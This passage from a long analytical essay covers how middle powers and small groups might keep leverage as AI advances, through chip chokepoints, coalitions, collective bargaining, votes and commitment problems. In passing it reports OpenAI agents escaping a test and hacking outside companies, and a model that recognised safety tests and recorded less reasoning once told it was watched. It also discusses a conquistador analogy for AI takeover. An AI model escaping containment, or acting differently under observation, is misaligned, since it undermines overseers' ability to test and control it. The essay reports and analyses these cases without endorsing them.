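Davidson also values adoption because the more a country uses an AI company's models, the more money the company would lose by cutting it off. But the country would usually lose much more. Suppose it pays $10 billion a year to AI companies that sell $200 billion worth of services worldwide, and its businesses gain $100 billion from using them. A cut-off would cost the companies $10 billion, or 5 percent of their sales, and the country $100 billion. The US government, which made the decision in June, would lose only some tax revenue and the companies' goodwill.

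A country can reduce this imbalance by making sure it can switch to other models. If open-weight models could provide 80 percent of the benefit, it would lose $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Hospitals, banks and ministries would have to design their software to work with several models, and somebody would have to keep enough chips in the country to run the replacements. This costs money in normal times, and a private company has little reason to pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Governments would probably have to require or subsidise it.

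### A national or shared model

If frontier models became far more valuable than others, free models would be a poor substitute. Leicht argues that if frontier systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington is too erratic to rely on, a country must either own such a system or be at the mercy of those who do. Critics, including Leicht himself, have questioned these premises, suggesting that countries close behind the frontier might do well enough, that negotiations with Washington might succeed, or that a different technical approach might let others catch up. In June, however, Leicht thought the evidence increasingly pointed towards the worst case.

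No middle power could easily afford this alone. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes a joint project organised like a private AI company, with enormous computing power, engineers hired away from the best laboratories, and as little political interference as possible. Treasuries would have to fund it as they fund warplanes, for the capability rather than for profit. If the project cost $500 billion over four years, members with a combined annual output of $20 trillion would pay about 0.6 percent of that output each year. They could afford that, but many of them already struggle to fund defence and pensions.

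The United States would probably try to stop the project. It could impose tariffs, end intelligence sharing, block exports of Nvidia's chips, or deny the project's engineers the American coding agents that their competitors use. The members would then have to threaten to withhold supplies such as ASML's machines. The project would therefore probably need a chokepoint to survive, so a joint model is not an alternative to holding one.

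Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* offers Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents for pooling resources, and suggests a partnership between India, France and Japan. European governments broke the American hold on airliners through Airbus, but the company took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries. It could survive that long because aircraft improve slowly. A joint AI project that took four years to build what American companies have today would start four years behind them. Its members would also have to agree on who could use the model and against whom.

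Davidson does not recommend that middle powers try to catch up, because he thinks they would find it very hard. They could protect themselves against a sudden cut-off much more cheaply by keeping open-weight models ready as replacements.

### Between Washington and Beijing

A country that two superpowers both want as a partner can ask for more from each. Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has critical minerals and cheap electricity. In June 2026 its AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, he signed Kazakhstan up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan has signed a data centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and that local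 officials put Chinese investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they take a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. Even so, Australia and Singapore both started or continued AI cooperation with Beijing within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration on November 15. Pax Silica is not a binding treaty, and by then it had 26 signatories, compared with WAICO's 37 members. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing needs to court third countries because it has fewer allies, which gives what he calls "swing countries" some power.

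Staying neutral works best while the two superpowers want partners more than secrecy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government which believes AI brings a decisive military advantage will guard its systems from third countries to stop its rival from learning about them. Such a government would see a neutral country as a possible source of leaks, and that country might have to choose a side or do without the best AI from both superpowers.

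Davidson wants even close American allies to have the option of changing sides. If the United States refused them enough AI for their national security and China offered it, he thinks they should be willing to turn to China and to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment there instead. The aim is to make refusing so damaging to the United States that it never does so. He concedes that politicians would not consider the idea now, but thinks this could change as they realise how powerful AI is becoming.

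Whether Washington would believe such a threat depends on whether the ally would gain by carrying it out. For example, an ally that has just lost American AI might value open-weight models at 30 and Chinese frontier AI at 70. If siding with China meant losing 60 in American protection and trade, switching would be worth only 10. The ally would stay with open models, and Washington could work that out in advance. If open models fell so far behind that they were worth only 5, the ally would do better to switch. The threat is therefore most believable when frontier AI is much more valuable than open models, which is also when the ally most needs the threat to work.

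Switching to China carries other risks. China could cut off its customers as suddenly as the United States did, and an ally that had broken with Washington would then have nobody else to turn to. If China got ASML's machines, it could learn from them how to build its own, and the Dutch would lose their leverage over both superpowers. Helping China catch up could also make the race more dangerous for everyone. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* notes that most middle powers still depend on Washington for weapons development, intelligence and the coordination of troops. The United States could therefore punish an ally for merely preparing to switch.

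A weaker version of the threat avoids some of these problems. The allies could announce that they would answer every cut in their AI access with a proportionate cut in chip supplies, but not offer the chips to China. They would still lose sales, but they would not be helping a country that many of them also fear.

### Coalitions so far

Middle powers that jointly threatened to withhold something would be harder to replace or punish than one acting alone. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made cooperation between middle powers his main theme at Davos in January 2026, and warned that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Canada has since joined the European Union's new defence procurement programme, negotiated a trade treaty with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and signed agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador. It is also developing satellites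 that do not depend on the United States, after restrictions on Starlink showed how heavily Ukraine relied on an American company.

GZERO Media reports that Canada's tariff talks with Washington collapsed in August, partly because the United States wanted to limit Canada's freedom to make new trade alliances. Washington put a 50 percent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it. Canada's response shows that a middle power can refuse a superpower's demands, though other countries may not help it bear the cost. Hindustan Times suggests collective economic security agreements, in which members would promise in advance to respond together if a superpower used tariffs against one of them.

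In the autumn, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier AI models. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as only a call to action, but suggests it may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

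*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies test models before release and let independent auditors examine them. A company that earned $30 billion a year in those markets would rather pay $5 billion for tests than lose access. But it could not comply if the US government forbade it to show its models to foreign auditors. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on an agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

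The idea of a middle-power coalition gained new urgency in November, when the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. In *After Shenzhen, Europe Should Convene the Middle Powers*, Bertoldi and Buti point out that the meeting produced no grand bargain or binding territorial commitments, but they still see a return to the nineteenth-century practice of a few powers settling disputes among themselves. They want the European Union to invite middle powers to a summit on a few concrete priorities.

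### Why middle powers struggle to act together

The columnist Gideon Rachman supports cooperation between middle powers but doubts that it can free them from dependence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he says American and Chinese dominance of AI will worsen an existing dependence. The longer Spanish version of his column, Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, lists technology, energy and diplomacy as the areas where middle powers will struggle most. Europe already gets a large share of its digital services from American companies like Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Rachman sees little chance that Europe or Japan will catch up in AI, because the leading American companies have far more capital and computing power.

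Middle powers' interests also differ. In September, France pressed the European Union to lift sanctions on one Russian oligarch, and Luxembourg then demanded the same for another. The EU lifted both, which annoyed many members. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media that middle powers each have strengths but have not found a way to combine them. They would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to change course on AI, and he thinks they have little ability to do so. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) adds that the superpowers may try to obstruct them.

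Differences over AI could be especially hard to settle because each member has something different to sell. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, while Spain or Brazil could offer little more than customers and electricity. A reader of Davidson's plan asked whether middle powers would remain a bloc if a few of them had most of the data centres, or would make separate deals with the United States. Washington could encourage separate deals by offering the Netherlands and Taiwan excellent terms, leaving the others with much less to bargain with.

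Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center replies that middle powers can succeed if they choose narrow issues and avoid confronting the superpowers directly. ASEAN has nearly abolished tariffs between its members by concentrating on matters that outsiders care less about. In July, ten European countries launched a joint ballistic missile defence programme, and Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft together. The Middle Power Moment similarly predicts that different groups of countries will work on different issues rather than form a permanent united front.

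This reply is convincing for defence and trade, but it only partly applies to AI. Superpowers care intensely about who gets advanced chips and models, so a coalition that tried to control these would inevitably come into conflict with them. It could take less provocative steps, such as sharing laboratories for testing models, reporting accidents to one another or buying computing power together. These steps would make the members safer and better informed, but would not force Washington to keep selling them chips and models.

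Davidson himself thinks that stronger middle powers could make war more likely, since there would be more powerful states, and that these states could race harder and make weapons such as engineered diseases harder to control. He weighs these risks against the danger of depending on one country's political system, whose failure would affect everyone, and the possibility that middle powers could press the superpowers to slow down.

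### What would still work after superintelligence

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives the most pessimistic account of how long these options would last. Its central premise is that access to AI overwhelmingly determines which countries prevail. An intelligence explosion would then widen the leader's advantage until it became decisive. If so, a middle power's efforts to gain leverage must succeed before that point. The model leaves out international agreements to prevent dangerous AI development, and it gives less weight to factories, minerals and nuclear weapons than Davidson does.

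The options differ in how long they would last, and much depends on whether one power leads or several compete. The table gives a rough assessment based on the earlier arguments about bargaining and growth.

| Option | If one power leads | If several powers compete |
|---|---|---|
| Chip chokepoint | Lasts until the leader can make the part itself, perhaps a few years | Lasts somewhat longer if the rivals bid for the part, though each would try to replace it |
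| Minerals and land | Last longer, unless the leader finds other sources or takes them by force | Valuable, but may make the country a battleground |
| Hosting data centres | Little value once the leader can build enough at home | Some value, because rivals need many sites |
| Shares in AI companies | Valuable only while the leader respects foreign property | The same, for each country in which the state owns shares |
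| Fast adoption | Makes people richer but gives little leverage | Helps the country pay its way, and suppliers compete for its custom |
| National or shared model | Too weak, unless it stays close to the leader's | Could make the group one of the competing powers |
| Playing one power against another | Impossible | Works until the powers make a pact |

Selling to the leader, buying from it and supporting its diplomacy are mainly useful before superintelligence, when the leader still wants customers and allies. After that, a small country would rely more on what it owned and could defend. Nuclear weapons might still protect a few countries from invasion.

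Countries might also use their early leverage to get something that would outlast it. The Netherlands and Taiwan could ask for more than cheaper access, such as shares in AI companies, computing power on their own territory or a part in governing the most advanced systems. Davidson warns that middle powers will have less to bargain with the longer they wait. But they are unlikely to ask now, while most of their governments are still debating how to get people to use AI at work.

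If the superintelligent systems obeyed nobody, an access agreement with Washington would be worthless, because Washington could not deliver the access it had promised. Middle powers would have gained most from whatever they had done earlier to make the superpowers test their systems or slow down. A country with no AI industry would have had as much reason to press for this as the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based.

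## Options for small coordinated groups without a territory

Firms, professions, unions, open-source communities and political movements have no land to tax or borders to close. Their main asset is people who can act, or refuse to act, together. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups usually manage this better than large ones. AI's effect on this advantage is much less certain. The evidence consists of theoretical essays, a disputed historical comparison, several open letters and some early data on software.

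Olson studied benefits that every member of a group receives, whether or not they helped obtain them. Suppose a tax change is worth $1 million to an industry, and a campaign for it costs $50,000. If the industry has five firms, each gains $200,000, so any one of them would profit even after paying for the whole campaign. If it has 1,000 firms, each gains only $1,000. None would pay for the campaign alone, and each would rather let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

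Members of a small group notice when somebody fails to contribute. A large group has to find its members, agree on an aim and collect money before it can act. Large groups that do organise often offer benefits that only members can have, as unions have done with insurance.

### When everyone can organise cheaply

AI could make organising much cheaper and easier. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier thinks legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. In one example, the agents of 10,000 residents learn that a factory wants to increase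 its emissions, and almost instantly name a joint price for accepting the increase.

Suppose a factory's emissions would harm each of 10,000 residents by $200, or $2 million in total, and would earn the factory $5 million. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent. An equal split of the $3 million surplus would give them $3.5 million, or $350 each, which is too little for any resident to justify hiring a $10,000 lawyer alone. But if the factory has a right to pollute, it will want at least $5 million to stop, and clean air is worth only $2 million to the residents, so the emissions go ahead and the residents get nothing.

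Krier accepts that somebody has to choose these starting rights, and he leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need cash, and that agents would need a state to enforce their contracts. So easy bargaining helps a group most after it has won a political contest over who owns what.

Making groups easier to organise would not end free riding, though agents could reduce it. Each of the 1,000 firms in the tax example could promise $55 on condition that at least 950 firms sign. Those promises would raise enough money, and a firm that stayed out to save $55 would risk losing $1,000 if too few others signed.

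People who hold out for more money are harder to deal with. Krier suggests that homeowners privately tell a computer program the least they would accept from a developer, and that the program then offers everyone the same payment. He thinks owners would have reason to be honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal without increasing their payment. But if the payment has to satisfy everybody, the owner with the highest minimum sets it and can raise it by exaggerating. Krier would also tax owners on the prices they claim, which would discourage exaggeration.

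AI agents that help groups organise would be of little use to five firms seeking a tax change, because their owners can already meet easily. The agents would be much more useful to a thousand scattered firms, or to the ten million taxpayers who would lose from the change. Small groups would therefore lose much of their advantage in organising. They would keep the advantage that each member has a large stake in the result, and five people would still find it easier than a thousand to keep a plan secret.

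Easier communication could also make it harder for groups to be heard. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching and contracting but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They leave open whether people would be better off overall. A reader of Krier's essay gave the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to customise that employers struggle to tell who is really interested. If legislators received a million petitions written by agents, they would learn little about how many people cared. A movement would have to show its strength through something that still takes human effort, such as attending a meeting or going on strike.

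### The conquistador comparison

People who think a small group could defeat much larger powers often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s. Daniel Kokotajlo made the comparison in 2020 in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He wrote mainly about AI systems that obey nobody, but his argument also applies to people with AI advisers.

| Leader | European soldiers | What he achieved | Epidemic or civil war |
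|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at the start, 1,000 at the end | Conquered the Aztec capital | Smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at the start | Captured the Inca emperor and began the conquest of his empire | Both |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Neither |

Kokotajlo argues that better technology helped the conquistadors but cannot fully explain their success. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good. He guesses that experience made much of the difference. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports along the African coast. They knew how to exploit local quarrels,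 and each victory brought them allies for the next battle.

Those allies are also the main problem with the comparison. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the story that small bands of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives". Laura Matthew's *Memories of Conquest* (2012) describes a similar pattern further south, where many thousands of native allies invaded Central America alongside a few hundred Spaniards between 1524 and 1528.

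Kokotajlo treats these alliances as evidence of the conquistadors' diplomatic skill. But the city-state of Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and its leaders may have been using Cortés as much as he was using them. The alliance would have formed either way, so it is weak evidence of who was cleverer. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the region, although the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status.

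Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and most of the other leaders before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war over the throne. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease mattered more than technology or strategy. One pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. Afonso's success without an epidemic is his best reply, but Afonso only wanted ports, not empires like the ones Cortés and Pizarro sought.

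The conquerors depended on ships, weapons and men that larger societies had supplied, although Kokotajlo says they more or less succeeded without support from home. Cortés doubled or tripled his Spanish force by defeating an army the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him and recruiting the survivors. Afonso was carrying out a plan he had made with the Portuguese king, who sent him reinforcements.

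Kokotajlo also did not choose his cases from a full list of attempts. Asked about failures, he mentioned six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas and found little before starving. Counting those with Cortés and Pizarro would give a success rate of between 14 and 25 percent, though most of the failures never found an empire to attack. Europeans also failed against organised opponents. Portugal and the Habsburgs wasted enormous numbers of men and sums of money in North Africa, according to *Empires of the Weak*, a review in the Asian Review of Books of a book by the political scientist J. C. Sharman. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attributes early European expansion to local allies, and even more to the Europeans' deference to powerful states they could not defeat.

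The cases show that a few hundred people can change a war between large factions that are already close to fighting. They are weaker evidence that a group can do this by outwitting others, especially if everyone has a good AI adviser. Such an adviser might have warned the Inca emperor not to meet Pizarro with only his retinue. A group would have an advantage in cunning if it alone had access to the best AI, which is also what makes AI-enabled coups possible.

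### Employees whom AI companies still need

A group that stays within the law can withhold its work. AI companies still need the researchers and engineers who train their models, and many of these people made a joint public request on July 28, 2026. akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories (2026) lists 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in a post from August 2.

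In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies say that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a coordinated slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause.

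The letter had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI publicly supported its aim in a statement that appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An earlier letter was more confrontational. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in it that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, compared with less than a quarter of the new letter's signatories, probably in part because agreeing with one's employer is safer.

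Politicians and executives took up the subject over the following weeks. The American congressman Gottheimer called for mandatory rules in his statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. Observer's column *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access to its laboratory, and that China suspects the calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up.

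It is hard to know how much of this the employees caused. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of several state AI laws also cited such incidents and called them a "warning shot".

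Competition continued anyway. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to be the first to do so.

The employees had not threatened to withhold anything. A strike would put much more pressure on a company. Suppose that 200 engineers run a laboratory's largest training projects and replacing them would take six months. If its rivals are only four months behind, a strike could let them overtake it. But the laboratory could not safely meet a demand to slow down while its rivals' engineers kept working, so employees would have to strike at several companies at once.

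Employees at rival AI companies have already tried to coordinate. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its AI, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand of their employees urged both companies to resist. The Pentagon could still get what it wanted if only one company agreed.

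AI companies are trying to automate AI research, which threatens these employees' leverage. If AI systems did 90% of the research, a company might keep its lead during a strike by running more copies of them. The employees therefore have the most leverage before the event they are worried about.

Unions of electricians or crane operators may keep their leverage longer, since an employer would need capable robots to replace them. Licensed professions also have legal protection. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a hospital needs the doctor even when an AI system chooses the drug. The hospital would keep needing doctors for this unless legislators changed the law, but better technology gives it a reason to lobby for that change.

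### Bargaining over information

AI companies also need what journalists, researchers, artists and users produce, but they rarely need any one person's work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that this leaves producers with almost no bargaining power. Copying information costs next to nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers have traditionally relied on copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of drawing useful conclusions from a text, but AI makes it much easier to extract the parts that copyright does not protect.

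Vincent and colleagues want producers to form joint organisations that hold their information and negotiate over its use. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 newspapers' archives together add $1 billion to the value of an AI model, but leaving out any one archive would reduce the model's value by only $10,000. A newspaper that bargains alone can get at most $10,000. If all the newspapers bargain together and split the gain equally with the AI company, they get $500 million, or $50,000 each.

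Newspapers selling their archives as a group would need almost every newspaper to join. If 10,000 newspapers had archives worth $1 billion to a buyer, half of the archives might provide 90 percent of that benefit. If the owners of that half sold cheaply, the other 5,000 newspapers could add only $100 million. Half of that would give them $50 million, or $10,000 each, which is no more than each could have got alone.

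American competition law might treat such an organisation as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly that it is allowed. Members would also have to stop AI companies from getting the same material without permission, and would need a reliable way to estimate its value. They could not take back what existing models have already learned.

Some people want to make information and models freely available to everyone. Vincent and colleagues argue that when everybody can analyse the same public information, those with the most money gain most, because they can best act on what they learn. They fear that investors would keep merging their capital until very few people, or even one, controlled it, which they call a "capital singularity". This mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure how strong it is. Their argument also largely leaves out that free models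 help small firms avoid monopoly prices.

Automation would reduce the need for much of this information. AI systems can already learn some skills by trial and error and produce text for training other systems. But they cannot work out from old text what a patient's new scan shows or what happened at yesterday's council meeting. People who control new or private information will therefore probably keep their leverage longer than those who own archives, at least until AI companies have enough sensors and robots to collect it themselves. Auditors also need private information, because a test shows little about a model that was trained on the answers.

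### Tools, audits and lawsuits

Large companies rely on free software that small communities maintain. The maintainers cannot withhold code they have already released, because anyone may copy it and continue the work, but companies need the maintainers' updates and knowledge of how the program behaves. AI is weakening that dependence. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, became a prominent example of how much a small team can do with AI. If a small team can now quickly port a program, meaning adapt it to a different programming language or system, a large company that is unhappy with a tool's maintainers can also replace the tool more easily.

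Communities that build on open-weight models have the added weakness of depending on companies that can afford to train those models. Willison reports that Anthropic, responding to a 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, said it had never advocated banning them but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would leave these communities with less to build on. They have little to offer the leading companies in return, beyond work that may attract customers and useful improvements.

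Auditors offer independence, which AI companies cannot produce for themselves. A company's own claim that its model is safe persuades few people, and a test by its own AI system is hardly more convincing if that system obeys the company. Automation can do most of an auditor's work, but somebody independent is still needed. Observer compares AI models to new drugs, which companies may develop freely but must test before they sell.

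An auditor that cannot block a sale can only put pressure on a company through bad publicity. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Companies would need an auditor's approval only if customers, insurers or the law required it. Even then, a company that chose its own auditors could look for lenient ones.

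A class action can give a scattered group some of the power of an organised one, because it lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Few of the authors whose books Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries could have afforded to sue alone, but in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action.

Companies will still need to obey the courts after superintelligence, because they rely on courts to enforce their contracts. But AI might make lawsuits so cheap that courts could not keep up. Lawsuits are also of little use against a government that ignores judgments, and a company that expects to make trillions may treat damages as a business expense.

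### Holding the deciding votes

A political movement can try to supply the last few votes that a coalition needs. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the numbers after the American elections of November 2026. The Democrats won 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so if all the Democrats agree, they need four Republicans. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

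Four Republican senators who cared a lot about AI could demand changes to a bill that the president was willing to sign. Their leverage would disappear if twenty of their colleagues were also ready to vote for it, because the Democrats could then choose which Republicans to deal with. They would also have much less leverage if the president vetoed the bill, since four extra votes are far too few to override the veto.

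Voters can decide a close race in the same way, but an organised 2 percent would have made no difference in Texas, where the Democrats won by 11 points. Most Americans already say they want stronger rules, and Wiblin reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But politicians respond more to people who will change their vote over an issue, and Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash.

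He thinks large majorities in Congress may support some narrower measures, including legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. This protection would also strengthen the position of those companies' employees, because they could warn the public with less fear of punishment.

Politicians will need votes as long as elections decide who governs, however much work AI does. Automation could still indirectly weaken a group whose votes can decide an election, if AI made it easy to win over other voters in its place or if leaders no longer needed to respect election results.

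### Five people and thousands of agents

AI lets a few people do the work of a large company, but small firms may not gain the most from it. Imagine twenty firms with five employees each that compete for customers who spend $100 million a year on a kind of software. At first they produce equal amounts and each sells $5 million worth. Then one of them rents 2,000 AI agents for $1 million a year and produces ten times as much. If sales are proportional to output and total spending does not change, that firm's sales rise to about $34 million a year, and each of the others' fall to about $3.4 million.

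| Who has agents | The first firm's sales | Its cost for agents | What it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Only the first firm | $34 million | $1 million | $33 million |
| All twenty firms | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

Once its rivals have agents too, the first firm is worse off than it was before anyone had them. It can't give up its agents, because its sales would fall to about $0.5 million. Customers get ten times as much software for the same money, and the companies that rent out the agents earn $20 million a year.

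Even the second row may be too optimistic, because customers do not automatically buy more when a firm produces more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing code was evidently not the only obstacle, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

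Checking thousands of agents would be especially hard for five people. If each of the 2,000 agents made one decision a day that needed approval, the five employees, doing nothing else for eight hours, would have 72 seconds for each one. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect that agents may soon carry out long, complex tasks with little direct human oversight, and they treat what institutions this would require as an open question.

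Any lasting advantage would have to come from something rivals could not also rent. Compute is one possibility, but a small firm would struggle to get it. A rich competitor can rent far more agents, and the supplier can raise its prices, cut the firm off or enter the firm's market itself. A long contract at a fixed price would protect the firm for a while.

Trust is harder to buy than good code. A hospital that has used a firm's software safely for ten years has a reason to stay, even if a newcomer's agents write equally good code. But customers also want a supplier that can pay for a serious mistake, so a firm with five employees and few assets may need insurance before a hospital will deal with it. Legal standing could also help a small firm. If only licensed firms may handle patient records or certify a bridge, new competitors have to wait for a licence however many agents they have.

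The firm's head start is also valuable if it uses the time well. Six months as the only firm with agents would earn it about an extra $14 million. If it spent all of that on more agents, it would have no advantage left once its rivals had rented as many. It could instead spend the money on obtaining a licence, insuring itself and signing long contracts with customers, which its rivals could not copy just by renting the same agents.

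## Agreements that must hold after the weaker side has lost its leverage

Courts enforce the licences and long contracts that protect a small firm after its head start has gone, but no court will enforce the promise a future superpower makes to a country in return for help. By the time the promise is due, the superpower may no longer need the country and may be strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They have studied it with mathematical models and historical cases that do not involve AI, and nobody has yet tried most of the remedies proposed for superintelligence.

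### Why a declining state may choose war

War destroys things that both sides want, so they could nearly always do better by agreeing on a division without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. They may bluff about their strength or determination and misjudge each other. But they can also fight when they understand each other perfectly, because neither can be sure that the other will keep the deal.

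Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 100 a year for ten years. They are evenly matched this year, but from next year the leader would win almost any war. If the follower fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole 1,000 and loses 20 in the fighting, so it can expect 480. If it stays at peace, it can get at most 100 this year and 10 in each later year, or 190 in all, so it prefers to fight.

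Both sides would gain from an enforceable deal. If the leader would also lose 20 in a war, each side can expect 480 from fighting, while a treaty that gave each side 50 a year would be worth 500 to each. The leader could sign such a treaty, but from next year it would gain 40 a year by breaking it, and the follower knows this.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same logic in several kinds of war. Peace fails when a single step in the shift of power is worth more than the fighting would destroy, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent next year, a war then would still be worth 385 to it, and the leader would have to offer at least that much. With the 100 from this year, the follower would get 485, slightly more than it expects from fighting now. Its chance of winning could fall five points every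 year without war ever becoming the better choice.

An intelligence explosion that made one state dominant within months would therefore be more dangerous than a slow rise to the same position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this case and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence.

According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. The follower may therefore attack even if it doesn't believe that the leader is greedy or plans to invade. Repeated dealings do not build enough trust if a single betrayal could permanently destroy the victim. Fearon compares such states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but dare not turn their backs on each other.

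Fear of a rival's rising power probably starts few wars by itself. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army and accepted a serious risk of war, but Fearon thinks they hoped at first that Russia would back down. Nuclear weapons should also make leaders more cautious. The follower in the example would accept 190 if war did it more than 310 in damage instead of 20, and a nuclear war would destroy almost everything. But fear of war would not improve the terms the follower got in peace.

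A small state could rarely win a war against the leader. If its chance of victory were 5 percent, fighting now would be worth only 30 to it, so the leader could keep the peace by offering very little. For such a state, the commitment problem usually leads to a bad bargain instead of a war. The closest it can come to fighting now is to withhold chips or materials while the leader still needs them.

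### Bargaining over power itself

If a promise fails because one side will become too strong, that side could agree to limit its strength. Chadefaux (2011) proves in *Bargaining over power* that shifts in power never lead to war in his basic model if states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. In the example, the leader would have to limit its strength enough that the follower could expect a little over 42 a year from next year on, instead of 10.

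States have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would soon have overtaken Britain's. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, Germany and several neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. The authority could fine members but not force them to obey. Its inspections would still have given early warning if a member had started to rearm. The arrangement also allowed Germany's economy to keep growing.

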